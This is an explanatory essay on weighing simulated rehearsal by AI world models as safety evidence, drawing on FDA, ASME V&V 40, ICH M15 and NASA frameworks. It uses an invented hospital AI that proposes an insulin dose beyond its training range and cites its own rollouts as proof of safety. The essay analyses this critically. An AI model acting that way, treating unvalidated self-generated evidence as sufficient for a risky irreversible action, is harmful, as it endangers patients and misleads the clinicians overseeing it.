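# How much should simulated rehearsal count as evidence that an AI action is safe?

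## Simulation, world models and rehearsed actions

Simulated rehearsal is the practice of running a proposed action through a simulator before taking it. Engineers have long rehearsed flights, crashes and medical treatments in software, and some AI systems now rehearse their own actions. Before moving a robot's arm or clicking a button on a website, such a system predicts the likely result of each option and takes the one with the best forecast. When the forecasts contain no harm, the system or its developer can present them as evidence that the action is safe. The weight this evidence deserves depends partly on the simulator and partly on what regulators call model risk, which covers how heavily a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.

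NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes models from simulations, though people often use the words interchangeably. A model is a description or representation of a system or process. A simulation imitates that system's behaviour by running the model on a particular scenario, with its starting conditions, assumptions and perhaps a sequence of actions. Computer simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). In the narrow sense, a computer simulation is a program that works through a mathematical model step by step. The equations usually describe continuous change, so the program divides time into short intervals and approximates the solution. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who warns that the results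 "are not automatically reliable" and that justifying them takes expertise from several fields.

### Engineered simulators and learned world models

People write an engineered simulator by taking equations that a theory or long experience supports, stating their assumptions and turning both into code. A crude simulator of blood sugar could rest on the single assumption that each unit of insulin lowers a certain patient's glucose by 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). From a reading of 400, ten units would bring the patient to 250 and eighteen units to 130, not far above normal. Serious glucose simulators have many equations, for instance for the passage of insulin from under the skin into the blood, but a reader can still find an assumption and dispute it. A doctor who suspects that large doses act more strongly can replace 15 with 20, redo the calculation and see that eighteen units would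 bring the patient to 40, a level at which people can lose consciousness.

Nobody writes the rules of a learned world model. Developers collect records of situations, of the actions that people or machines took in them, and of what came next, and then adjust the weights of a neural network until its predictions fit the records. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the usual form of the fitting. Training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as large as possible over all recorded steps:

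Σ log p_θ(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

Here h_t is the history of observations and actions up to time t, a_t is the action at that time, and o_{t+1} is the next observation. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to what actually happened. A world model of glucose trained this way might contain something close to "15 mg/dL per unit", a curve, or a rule that changes with the time of day. No clinician could read this from the weights, so the only way to find out is to query the model.

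In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how far the patterns in them generalise. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that conventional safety testing uses a trusted simulator to test an untrusted driving program. If the simulator is a learned model that generates video, they argue, it is itself unverified and has to be examined before its results can count. They also point out that most such models learn from logs in which a human driver or some other controller chose the actions, so the logs contain little about actions that driver or controller seldom took.

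Equation-based simulators also rely on data, so they differ less sharply from learned world models than this contrast suggests. Engineers tune the simulators' parameters to fit data, which NASA calls calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes climate models that use simplified formulas for processes too small to compute, with parameters that theory alone does not settle. Oefinger and colleagues treat neural simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene as a milder problem, because their output can be compared with the recording. In a fully learned world model, though, all of the dynamics come from data, so where the data run out, a reviewer has no separate equation to inspect.

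The term "world model" is used for so many things, from video generators to robot controllers, that Zhu calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous. A narrower sense is enough for rehearsal. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use the term for a predictor that takes actions into account and is used to compare possible courses of action, whether it works in images, text or internal codes. The dependence on actions is essential. A network that forecasts glucose from past readings alone might do well on a ward where doctors dose sensibly, because it averages over what those doctors usually do, but it can't forecast the effect of a specific dose, such as 18 units of insulin. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a similar point about traffic. When a simulator only replays recorded traffic, the other vehicles don't react to the simulated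 car, whereas in a closed-loop simulation they brake and swerve in response to it.

### How an AI system rehearses an action

Suppose that a system with a world model has to choose a dose of insulin. It goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the state of the patient from the history of readings and doses. A sensor measures glucose but does not show how much insulin from an earlier injection is still active, so the system has to infer that.
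2. A planner, the part of the system that searches among actions, proposes candidates, such as no insulin, 5 units or 10 units.
3. For each candidate the world model predicts the patient's state a few minutes later, takes that prediction as its new starting point, and predicts again, until it reaches a fixed time limit, the horizon. One such chain of predictions is a rollout.
4. A scoring rule turns each rollout into a number. The designers might give credit for every hour in the target range and a heavy penalty for a dangerous low.
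5. The system carries out the candidate with the best score, takes a new reading and begins again.

Planners often search over sequences of actions but usually execute only part of the sequence they choose. In the version Zhu describes, the planner looks for the sequence that minimises the expected distance between the predicted final state and a goal, executes only the first action, then plans again from the next observation. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors because each new observation brings the estimate closer to reality. It works best where mistakes are small and quick to correct, such as a slight drift in steering. It helps less with an insulin injection, which staff cannot undo; a later reading only allows them to treat its effects.

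Many world models are probabilistic. At each step they assign probabilities to a range of possible next states, and the program draws one at random. Two rollouts of the same dose from the same starting estimate can therefore end differently, and the share that end badly estimates the probability of harm under the model. A deterministic world model gives the same rollout every time unless someone varies the starting state or another input. The number of rollouts therefore means little unless we know what varied between them.

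A mistake at one step can pass through all the later ones. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a robot near an obstacle hidden from its sensors. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, and the world model predicts a clear path. The planner selects that path, which may be entirely correct given the information it has, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

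Such an error can easily start at the first step, because many world models replace raw observations with a compressed summary, the latent state. Compression reduces the compute needed for long rollouts, but it can discard information that matters. Zhu gives the extreme case of a system that maps every history to the same constant, so its next state is perfectly predictable but gives the planner no information. Wang and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which two histories look equivalent for predicting the score but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For an insulin system, recent exercise could be such a variable, since it can make the body more sensitive to insulin for hours.

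### Planning an action, training a policy and judging a policy

Robots, driverless cars and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on websites and with other tools) all use world models in 2026. Robotics has moved especially fast. At least ten robotics companies presented world models between May and August, according to *世界模型不只预测未来，机器人开始争夺“干预世界”的能力* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Systems use their models for different purposes, which Wang and colleagues divide into planning, learning from simulated experience, and evaluation.

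In planning, the system uses the world model while choosing an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of software agents, calls the common pattern "propose–simulate–score". *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to click "Purchase" that first has a model predict the next page, then changes its plan if the predicted page shows an error or an unintended charge. *Seer* (2026) likewise has an agent compare candidate actions before it runs any real tool. Robots can do the same with sequences of movements. Which parts of the world model matter depends on the planner's search, because the system acts on the model's predictions for the candidates the search finds.

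Developers can use rollouts to train a policy, the rule by which an AI system chooses actions, instead of or alongside costly trials in the world. The finished product may not include the world model. In *这个世界模型训练完就“退场”，机器人反而更能干了*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 金 (2026) describes one such robot model, ActEffect, from a robotics company and a group at Tsinghua University. During training, the policy proposes complete actions, including a first reaction, a rough proposal and a refined version. The world model predicts their effects, and the developers use these predictions as feedback to improve the policy. They then remove the world model, and the robot works without any lookahead. The policy reached an average success rate of 98.8% on LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks, and 80.3% on a version with seven kinds of changed conditions. The world model's mistakes may still affect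 the policy after the model is removed, since Wang and colleagues note that a policy can keep biases it picked up from simulated experience.

Developers can also use a world model to evaluate a policy without using it to choose the policy's actions. They let the policy act inside the model and count how often things go wrong. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, describes a system called WorldEval that ranks robot policies, including successive versions of the same policy, entirely in simulation. Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Its engineers can simulate events too rare to record in quantity, such as a tornado, and can test whether the car could safely have kept going where it actually yielded. Wang and colleagues say that an evaluator used this way has to be sufficiently independent of the system under test,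 and that the simulated conditions have to cover the circumstances in which the system will operate.

The same rollouts can serve more than one of these purposes. A planner may use them to choose an action, and the system may then present them to a human as proof that the action is safe.

### An invented case: the 18-unit dose

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to propose correction doses, which are extra insulin to bring down a high glucose reading. Too little insulin leaves the patient's blood sugar high, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, seizures, coma and death. The system has its own world model, which its developers fitted to patient records where the largest correction dose was 10 units.

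A patient's glucose is 400 mg/dL, and the AI proposes 18 units of insulin. As evidence for the dose, it presents 10,000 rollouts from its own world model, each simulating the six hours after the injection. The hospital considers any reading below 54 mg/dL (3.0 millimoles per litre) dangerous, and the patient's glucose doesn't fall that low in any of the rollouts. The planner also used these rollouts to choose the dose.

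A regulator has to decide whether rollouts like these can support the approval of such a device. The hospital has to set the limits within which the device may work, and the operator, here the doctor or nurse on duty, has to accept or refuse one dose for one patient. All three know that this world model, starting from this estimate of the patient's state, predicts no dangerous fall. They need to know how well that prediction applies to the actual patient.

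Engineers and regulators split this problem up with the help of four terms, for which NASA gives formal definitions. In plain words:

- Verification means checking that a model correctly implements and solves what its designers specified.
- Validation means measuring how well a model's output agrees with the real world for the intended use.
- Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce.
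- Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world itself, which remains however much anyone learns about the system as it stands.

The case involves both kinds of uncertainty. The speed at which the patient's dinner reaches the blood varies from one evening to the next, and some of that variation is chance. Whether 18 units would lower this patient's glucose by 15 or 20 mg/dL per unit is unknown because the records end at 10 units. A world model can represent chance through random draws, but it needs another method to represent its own lack of knowledge. A common one is to train several models separately and see where their predictions disagree.

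## Context of use and model risk

A regulator who received the 10,000 insulin rollouts would first consider the decision they are meant to support. The same glucose simulator could be good enough to compare two meal plans but far too crude to justify an 18-unit injection. Regulators use "credibility" to mean justified trust in a model's output for a stated context of use. How much proof they ask for depends on the model risk.

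Much of this thinking comes from V&V 40, a verification and validation (V&V) standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. Engineers already had standards on how to check a model. The V&V 40 committee wanted to determine "how much" checking a model needs for a particular use, according to its drafting-stage slides, *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its 2023 guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, on V&V 40, and FDA staff explained the guidance in a 2024 webinar of the same title.

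### From a question to a risk rating

The procedure begins with a question of interest, the specific decision or concern that the model is meant to help settle. The FDA wants a narrow question about the real world, so "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For a metal implant that might crack under repeated loading, a suitable question is whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads its makers anticipate.

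*In silico trials*, in its account of V&V 40, points out that engineers could usually answer such a question by experiment. The context of use sets out what modelling will contribute instead. It describes what the model represents, which inputs and outputs matter, and whether bench tests, animal studies or clinical data will also help answer the question. In the FDA's implant example, the maker combines the simulation with observations from physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor.

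The maker then rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much weight the model's output has in the decision relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, and the FDA recommends that makers consider both the probability and the severity of harm. A grid with influence on one axis and consequence on the other combines the two ratings into a model risk.

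Model risk is the harm a wrong decision would do to the patient, weighted by how far the decision relied on the model. The name is easy to misread as the chance that the model is wrong. At the webinar, an engineer asked whether this step assesses the model's robustness or the results of its going wrong, and Pras Pathmanathan, the FDA scientist who presented the guidance, said it assesses the results. Model risk can therefore be high for an excellent model, and it is low for a poor one if hardly anything depends on it.

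A simulation's influence can vary between two uses on the same device. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review of simulated blood flow through artificial heart valves, describes two such uses. Engineers may replace the laboratory test entirely with simulation when checking whether a valve leaves a large enough opening for the blood, but they combine simulation with experiments when checking whether the valve damages blood cells or causes clots. The simulation has more influence on the answer about the opening because there is no experimental evidence alongside it. Decision consequence, by contrast, depends only on what follows from a wrong answer.

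*VVUQ 40.1*, a worked example ASME published in 2026, is about the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone. The model identifies the worst-case tray size for fatigue testing. Since a physical test follows, the simulation doesn't have to prove that the tray will last. It still has some influence, because if it picks the wrong size, the laboratory will test a tray stronger than the weakest one on sale, and the result will look better than it should.

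Once engineers have rated the risk, they decide how thoroughly to check the model. The main tenet of V&V 40, according to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, is that the credibility required should match the model risk. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* assesses a simulation of wear in artificial knees against both V&V 40 and the FDA's guidance. It finds the simulation credible for uses with low to medium model risk, and only when tests and models ran in one particular mode. Basing a high-risk decision on the same simulation would require more evidence.

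If a maker can't carry out the checks that a use requires, ASME recommends redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore how much checking is needed. For example, a simulation too weak to replace a fatigue test might still help to choose which implant to test.

### The FDA's device guidance and learned models

The FDA's 2023 guidance sets out nine steps based on this logic. The maker states the question, describes the context of use and rates the model risk (steps 1 to 3). It then selects the evidence to collect, sets a level of rigour for each part of the work, and argues in advance that the plan will be adequate (steps 4 to 6). The FDA encourages makers to discuss the plan with its reviewers at this point. The maker then carries out the plan, judges whether the results support the intended use, and writes a report on the model's credibility, separate from the report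 on what the simulations predicted (steps 7 to 9).

For step 4, the guidance lists eight categories of evidence, from tests for software bugs to comparisons with bench experiments, animals, patients and whole populations. One category is calibration, but the FDA says a good fit to the tuning data often only complements validation, which tests the model on data that wasn't used to build it.

The FDA guidance applies only to models built on first principles, such as the laws of physics or a known biological mechanism. It expressly excludes statistical and data-driven models, including machine learning. If a product combines both kinds, the guidance covers only the first-principles parts. Pathmanathan advised makers to separate the two as far as possible and to consult other FDA resources about the learned parts. The insulin AI's world model is entirely learned, so the guidance doesn't cover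 it. The FDA could still review the model, but its developers couldn't use this guidance to argue that a particular set of checks was enough. The agency published a separate draft on AI-enabled device software in January 2025.

The guidance is still relevant to the insulin case because it covers simulations that run inside a device. Many makers simulate a device during development and send the results to the FDA for review. Other devices use a patient's data to simulate that patient and give the result to a clinician. Reviewers can't check the simulations that will guide treatment, because the device will run them only after it is on the market. FDA's *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2024) gives an example procedure for these devices. Developers collect clinical data from a group of people, split each person's data in two, build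 a personal model from one part and compare its predictions with the other.

The workflow assumes a device that solves differential equations, but a learned world model raises the same timing problem. A regulator would never see the rollouts for the patient whose glucose is 400 mg/dL. It would have to judge from other patients whether such rollouts can be trusted, and could then restrict the device to similar patients and doses.

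Someone at the webinar asked whether a manufacturer could win approval for a class III device, the FDA's highest risk category, on simulation alone if clinical testing was impractical. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, replied "in theory, absolutely", but expected it to be difficult. Model influence would be at its maximum and decision consequence close to its maximum, so the model would need very high credibility. Donaldson thought it would be easier to combine real clinical data with data from simulated trials.

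### Rules for drugs and for AI models

Drug regulators have adopted the same logic. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, adopted its guideline M15 on 29 January 2026. M15 covers evidence from models in drug development, such as models of how the body absorbs a dose, and explicitly includes artificial intelligence and machine learning. It took effect in the European Union on 23 July, according to the European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The FDA issued the final American text in June as a nonbinding recommendation, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026).

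A developer who wants to use such evidence fills in a table with six assessment elements. Five also appear in V&V 40: question of interest, context of use, model influence, consequence of wrong decision (called decision consequence in V&V 40) and model risk. M15 adds a sixth, model impact, which is how far the proposed approach departs from what regulators normally expect for such a question. It also specifies that model influence is generally high if the model's results are the only support for the decision.

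The developer rates influence, consequence, risk and impact as low, medium or high, and must justify each rating. Model impact has no counterpart in V&V 40's risk grid. A company replacing a customary clinical trial with simulations would depart far from normal practice, even if the drug was mild and an error would do little damage. M15 uses the impact rating to help developers and regulators plan and reach agreement early.

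The FDA applied V&V 40's ideas specifically to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). This draft deals with AI models whose output supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The FDA put it out for comment in January 2025, marked "Not for Implementation", and it is unclear whether a final version has followed. The draft has seven steps:

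1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility. The plan describes the model, the data and the training, and explains how developers will test the result on data that they kept apart from development.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
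7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two invented examples. In one, Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The model alone would determine who leaves, so its influence is high. If it is wrong, someone may have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

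Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks from images whether each vial holds the right volume. An incorrect volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch before releasing it. The FDA therefore rates the AI model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

M15 does not set a fixed model risk for mixed ratings like those of Drug B. The FDA text allows the model risk to follow whichever of influence and consequence matters more in the particular case, as long as the developer explains why. Two regulators who agreed on every fact about the vials could therefore reach different ratings under the two documents.

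### The simulator that replaced animal trials

In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of insulin-dosing algorithms, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The model, called the UVA/Padova simulator, came from researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padua who were working in the 2000s on an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. In such a device, a control algorithm reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump, so the person doesn't have to work out each dose.

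The acceptance covered only the step from simulation to a first trial in people, which researchers could take without testing on animals. They still needed clinical studies to show that the algorithm worked in people. The University of Virginia announced that the FDA had approved human testing "based solely on computer simulation experiments", and that this had cut development time from several years to six months. The first clinical study then recruited 20 adults in Virginia, Padua and Montpellier, and compared closed-loop control with their usual therapy during 22-hour stays.

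The simulator consists of equations for the stomach and gut, the movement of glucose through the body and the action of insulin. The developers created 300 virtual people (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing the parameters of these equations from distributions that describe real people with type 1 diabetes. They also modelled the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps, so the simulations tested algorithms against device errors as well as differences between people. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the simulations agreed with measurements in real people. Researchers could try many meals and insulin schedules because simulating a full day of closed-loop control took less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control methods.

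According to the same review, good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in patients, but the simulator can be used to test extreme situations, check that an algorithm is stable and rule out inefficient designs. Simulator errors do fairly little harm in these uses. If an algorithm sends virtual patients into hypoglycaemia, researchers can discard it, and they lose little even if the simulator was too pessimistic. If it does well, they still have to test it in people.

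The simulator also had gaps that nobody would find by running it more often. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added both effects. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, which used the simulator to compare two long-acting insulins, says that modeling daily variation extended the simulator's domain of validity from single meals to several in a row. The paper describes the FDA's acceptance as covering "certain insulin treatments", so the acceptance is still limited.

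The FDA made this decision ten years before V&V 40, but the standard's terms fit it well. The simulator had high influence on the decision to begin a human trial because there were no animal data. A bad algorithm could have hurt the volunteers, but the consequences of a mistake were limited because there were few volunteers and each session was short. If the FDA had used the same simulations to approve the device for unsupervised use at home, many more people would have been exposed, for months or years, and the same evidence would have had to support a much riskier decision.

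This acceptance doesn't extend to the insulin AI, which uses a different world model and whose rollouts would lead to an injection with no trial in between. Even if the hospital replaced the world model with the UVA/Padova simulator, the context of use would be new. The FDA accepted the simulator for testing control algorithms for people with type 1 diabetes, while the hospital would be using it to justify one very large correction dose for a patient who may not have that disease.

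### The model risk of the 18-unit dose

For the nurse or doctor on duty, the question of interest is whether this patient, with a glucose of 400 mg/dL, can receive 18 units of insulin now without their glucose falling below 54 mg/dL in the next six hours. The AI's proposal implies a context of use in which the world model predicts glucose after the injection, and the share of rollouts that fall below 54 mg/dL is the only evidence that the dose is safe.

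That makes model influence high. M15 rates it high when a model is the sole source of support, and at its webinar the FDA described almost the same case, a device that simulates a patient and whose output alone determines the therapy. The decision consequence is also high, since severe hypoglycaemia can kill.

It would be circular for a developer to lower the consequence rating because the rollouts show a tiny probability of harm. In a footnote to its 2025 draft, the FDA explains that decision consequence is independent of how the model is used, so the probability has to come from another source. The hospital's records contain no correction dose above 10 units, so they don't directly show how often 18 units causes a severe low. Because both ratings are high, the model risk is high.

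A regulator would ask whether the device may propose doses above 10 units to a whole class of patients, and a hospital would ask whether its own staff and equipment could handle any resulting lows. These broader questions would need separate ratings, because the regulator and hospital may have other evidence and a mistake could affect many more people.

When a model is not credible enough for its risk, Step 7 of the FDA's draft lists five options for developers: add other kinds of evidence, so that the model has less influence; check the model more rigorously or add development data; introduce controls that reduce the risk; change the modelling approach; or revise or reject the context of use. The illustrative ratings below show how some of these would affect the insulin case.

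| How staff use the rollouts | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They give 18 units because the rollouts show no harm | High | High | High |
| A nurse approves the 18 units after seeing only the rollouts | High | High | High |
| A doctor estimates the dose from the patient's earlier responses to insulin, and uses the rollouts as a further check | Low to medium | High | Medium or high |
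| They give 18 units on the rollouts alone, but measure glucose every 15 minutes and keep intravenous glucose ready | High | Medium | Medium or high |
| They use the rollouts to choose among doses up to 10 units that the hospital's protocol already permits | Low | Medium | Low or medium |

A nurse's signature by itself changes nothing, because the nurse has no information that didn't come from the world model. Influence falls when someone brings other evidence to the decision. Suppose that the day before, an injection of 6 units lowered this patient's glucose by 100 mg/dL, or about 16.7 per unit. At that rate, 18 units would lower it by 300, from 400 to 100. For the glucose to reach 54, each unit would have to lower it by

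(400 − 54) / 18 ≈ 19.2 mg/dL

This is only about 15% more than the patient's response the day before, and a day-to-day change of that size would not be surprising. The doctor now has a reason to doubt the dose, even though 10,000 simulated rollouts showed no problem. The estimate is crude and assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the dose, but it comes from a measurement on this patient rather than from the world model.

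By the same calculation, 10 units would bring the patient to 54 mg/dL only if each unit lowered glucose by 34.6 mg/dL, more than twice the previous day's response. Staff could instead give 10 units, wait several hours until most of the insulin has acted, and take a new reading before deciding whether to give more. The patient's glucose would stay high for longer, which has its own risks, but the hospital would be using the world model within the range of doses its developers trained it on.

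Unlike the doctor's estimate, frequent glucose measurements after an 18-unit injection come too late to inform the decision to inject, so the rollouts keep their full influence on it. The measurements reduce the consequence instead, because staff who see the glucose falling can give sugar before the patient has a seizure. In the FDA's vial example, the manufacturer measures the sample before releasing the batch, so the measurement is evidence for the decision and reduces the AI model's influence.

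### Whether the ratings are only opinion

Model influence and decision consequence have no units, so nobody can measure where "medium" ends and "high" begins, and two competent reviewers may disagree. The developer usually proposes the ratings and has an interest in low ones, which mean less work. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser on the webinar panel, conceded that the matter is "somewhat subjective sometimes" and pointed out that V&V 40 has no way to calculate a final value for credibility. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a study of simulated blood flow through a test nozzle, describes the decision that a model is sufficiently validated as "often subjective", even after engineers have carefully quantified the uncertainties.

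The ratings are defensible because someone has to make the judgement anyway. A hospital that accepts the rollouts without any rating has also decided that they are good enough for the risk, but it hasn't written down why. Under M15 or the FDA's procedures, the developer has to give reasons for each rating, and a regulator can dispute them one at a time. Much of this can happen before anyone knows the validation results, when it is harder to fit the standard of proof to the evidence. The scale also has fixed points. A model that is the only source of evidence has high influence, and a decision that could kill someone has a high consequence unless there is independent reason to think death very unlikely. The 18-unit dose meets both conditions, so reviewers who would disagree about the middle of the scale should still agree on its ratings.

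Engineers can also replace part of the judgement with a measurement. The nozzle study proposes that the acceptable error of a model should depend on the model risk. In its example, a model predicts the shear stress on blood so that engineers can judge whether it will damage red blood cells. They can compare the model's error with the margin between the predicted stress and the level that does damage. Similarly, if a glucose model predicts a lowest reading of 130 mg/dL and danger begins at 54, an error of up to 76 would not change the answer, but if it predicts 60, an error of 7 could hide a dangerous low. Someone still has to decide how certain to be that the error is within the margin, but that is a more definite question than whether the model is "good enough".

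The objection has more force against ratings that describe how people ought to use a model. M15 defines influence as the *intended* weight of the model's results. A manufacturer may rate influence as low because its instructions tell clinicians to consider other information too. But on a busy night shift, staff may accept whatever dose appears on the screen, and then the real influence is high. The FDA's 2025 draft partly addresses this by recommending that developers evaluate the performance of the human and the AI together when a human takes part in the decision. A hospital could do this in a simulation by adding some plainly excessive doses to the AI's proposals and counting how many of those doses the staff reject.

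## How credibility is graded

A high model risk means that a model needs a lot of proof, but it doesn't specify what developers should prove. Several standards therefore divide credibility into factors, such as software quality or the match with experiments, and describe weaker and stronger ways to address each one. Developers set a target for every factor before they start work, aim higher where the model risk is higher, and compare the results with the targets afterwards. For the insulin AI's 18-unit dose, all the targets would be high.

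### The thirteen factors of V&V 40

The published version of V&V 40, the medical-device standard, has thirteen credibility factors in three groups. The questions in the right-hand column apply them to a glucose simulator.

| Group | Factor | Question for a glucose simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Software quality assurance | Do the developers test the software, record its faults and control new versions? |
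| Verification | Numerical code verification | Does the code give the right answer to problems with a known solution? |
| Verification | Discretization error | Would the forecast change if the program advanced in steps of one minute instead of five? |
| Verification | Numerical solver error | How much error remains when the program stops refining an approximate answer? |
| Verification | Use error | Could someone enter a dose in the wrong units? |
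| Validation | Model form | Do the equations describe the action of insulin well enough? |
| Validation | Model inputs | How precisely do the developers know each patient's sensitivity to insulin? |
| Validation | Test samples | How many real patients supplied the comparison data, and how varied were they? |
| Validation | Test conditions | Which doses and meals did those patients receive? |
| Validation | Equivalency of input parameters | Did the simulated patients receive the same doses and meals as the real ones? |
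| Validation | Output comparison | How did the developers compare predicted with measured glucose, and how well did the two agree? |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Did the developers check the lowest glucose reading, or only the average? |
| Applicability | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | Do the patients and doses in the tests resemble those in the proposed use? |

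The ASME committee's slides from the drafting stage show how the grading developed. An April 2012 draft had five numbered levels, with unsophisticated work at the bottom for low-risk applications and sophisticated work at the top. By February 2014 the committee was instead describing activities in words, ordered from low to high credibility. For example, the slides list three grades for analyzing how sensitive the results are to the inputs: no analysis, analysis of the inputs that developers expect to matter most, and analysis of every input across its full range. The published standard also uses descriptions, and developers may write their own.

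The slides grade the rigour of output comparison in four steps. Suppose a patient receives 8 units of insulin, the simulator predicts a lowest glucose reading of 130 mg/dL, and staff measure 112.

1. At the weakest grade, the developers plot the predicted and measured curves and judge by eye whether they look alike.
2. At the next grade, they calculate the difference, which is 130 − 112 = 18 mg/dL.
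3. At the third, they include the uncertainty on one side of the comparison. If the glucose meter can be wrong by 6 mg/dL in either direction, the simulator's error is between 12 and 24, so it really did predict too high a value.
4. At the strongest grade, they include the uncertainty on both sides. Suppose the developers don't know exactly how much insulin from an earlier injection was still active, and this could move the prediction by 16 mg/dL in either direction.

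If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine to

√(6² + 16²) ≈ 17 mg/dL

The difference of 18 is only slightly larger than this. Developers who stopped at the third grade might have blamed the simulator's equations for an error that came mostly from not knowing the patient's starting state.

A simulator used to compare two meal plans might need only the second grade, while one used to justify an 18-unit injection should reach the fourth. Even the fourth grade describes only how carefully the developers made the comparison, not how close the prediction was. V&V 40 treats agreement as a separate part of output comparison. Developers grade it by whether it was satisfactory for all, some or none of the important comparisons, and they also have to decide what counts as satisfactory.

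### The FDA's eight categories of evidence

The eight categories in the FDA's device guidance sort evidence by where it comes from:

1. Code verification results show that the software correctly implements the mathematical model.
2. Model calibration evidence shows how well the model fits the data that its developers used to tune it.
3. Bench test validation compares the model with laboratory experiments.
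4. In vivo validation compares it with measurements in living animals or people.
5. Population-based validation compares a group of virtual patients with a group of real ones, without matching individuals.
6. Emergent model behaviour is a known phenomenon that the model reproduces although nobody built it in.
7. Model plausibility is the argument that the equations, assumptions and inputs are reasonable, without any test of the output.
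8. The last category covers estimates of numerical error and uncertainty in the simulations that will inform the actual decision.

A maker picks the categories that suit its device, then chooses credibility factors and grades within each category. For example, V&V 40's factors for test samples and test conditions fit under the bench test category.

The categories differ in what they can show about a single patient. A glucose simulator might correctly predict that 3% of a group will have dangerously low blood sugar but pick the wrong people. The correct rate is still good population-based evidence, and it could help a regulator compare two dosing rules. A nurse needs to know about one person, so in vivo validation with predictions for individual patients would be more useful to them.

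The guidance excludes learned models. If its categories were applied to one, the model would have little plausibility evidence, because it has no equations to justify. Its emergent behaviour would also be hard to interpret. Nobody programmed a learned glucose model to reproduce the early-morning rise in glucose, but the rise was probably in its training records, so reproducing it shows only that the training worked.

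### NASA's numbered levels

NASA issued its modelling standard, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current revision, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024, but the scale described here comes from the 2016 revision. Engineers use the scale to score eight factors from 0 to 4. Three cover building the model: data pedigree (the origin and quality of the data behind it), verification and validation. Three cover using it: input pedigree, uncertainty characterization and results robustness (how thoroughly engineers know what would change the results). The last two are the model's history of use and the management of the modelling work.

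The validation scores, applied to a glucose model, run roughly as follows:

- 0: There is not enough evidence to judge.
- 1: The idea behind the model suits the problem and agrees with what is already known about insulin.
- 2: The most important predictions agree with data from a sufficiently similar system, such as patients with a different type of diabetes.
- 3: All the important predictions agree with data from the real system in representative conditions, such as hospital patients in a supervised study.
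- 4: All predictions agree with data from the real system, in its real setting, over the full range of operation.

If the hospital allowed the insulin AI to propose 18 units, it could not score a 4, because a 4 must cover the "full range of operation" and the AI's developers have no real data above 10 units.

The numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them, so moving from 1 to 2 may take far more or far less work than moving from 3 to 4. This means an average of the eight scores would mean little. NASA's engineers report each factor separately, and the programme that relies on the model decides how high each score has to be.

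### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

V&V 40 is voluntary and the FDA's guidance is nonbinding, but the European Union has put a credibility assessment into law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs type-approval, the official approval of a vehicle design, for fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III covers virtual toolchains, the combinations of simulation tools that manufacturers use to test an automated driving system.

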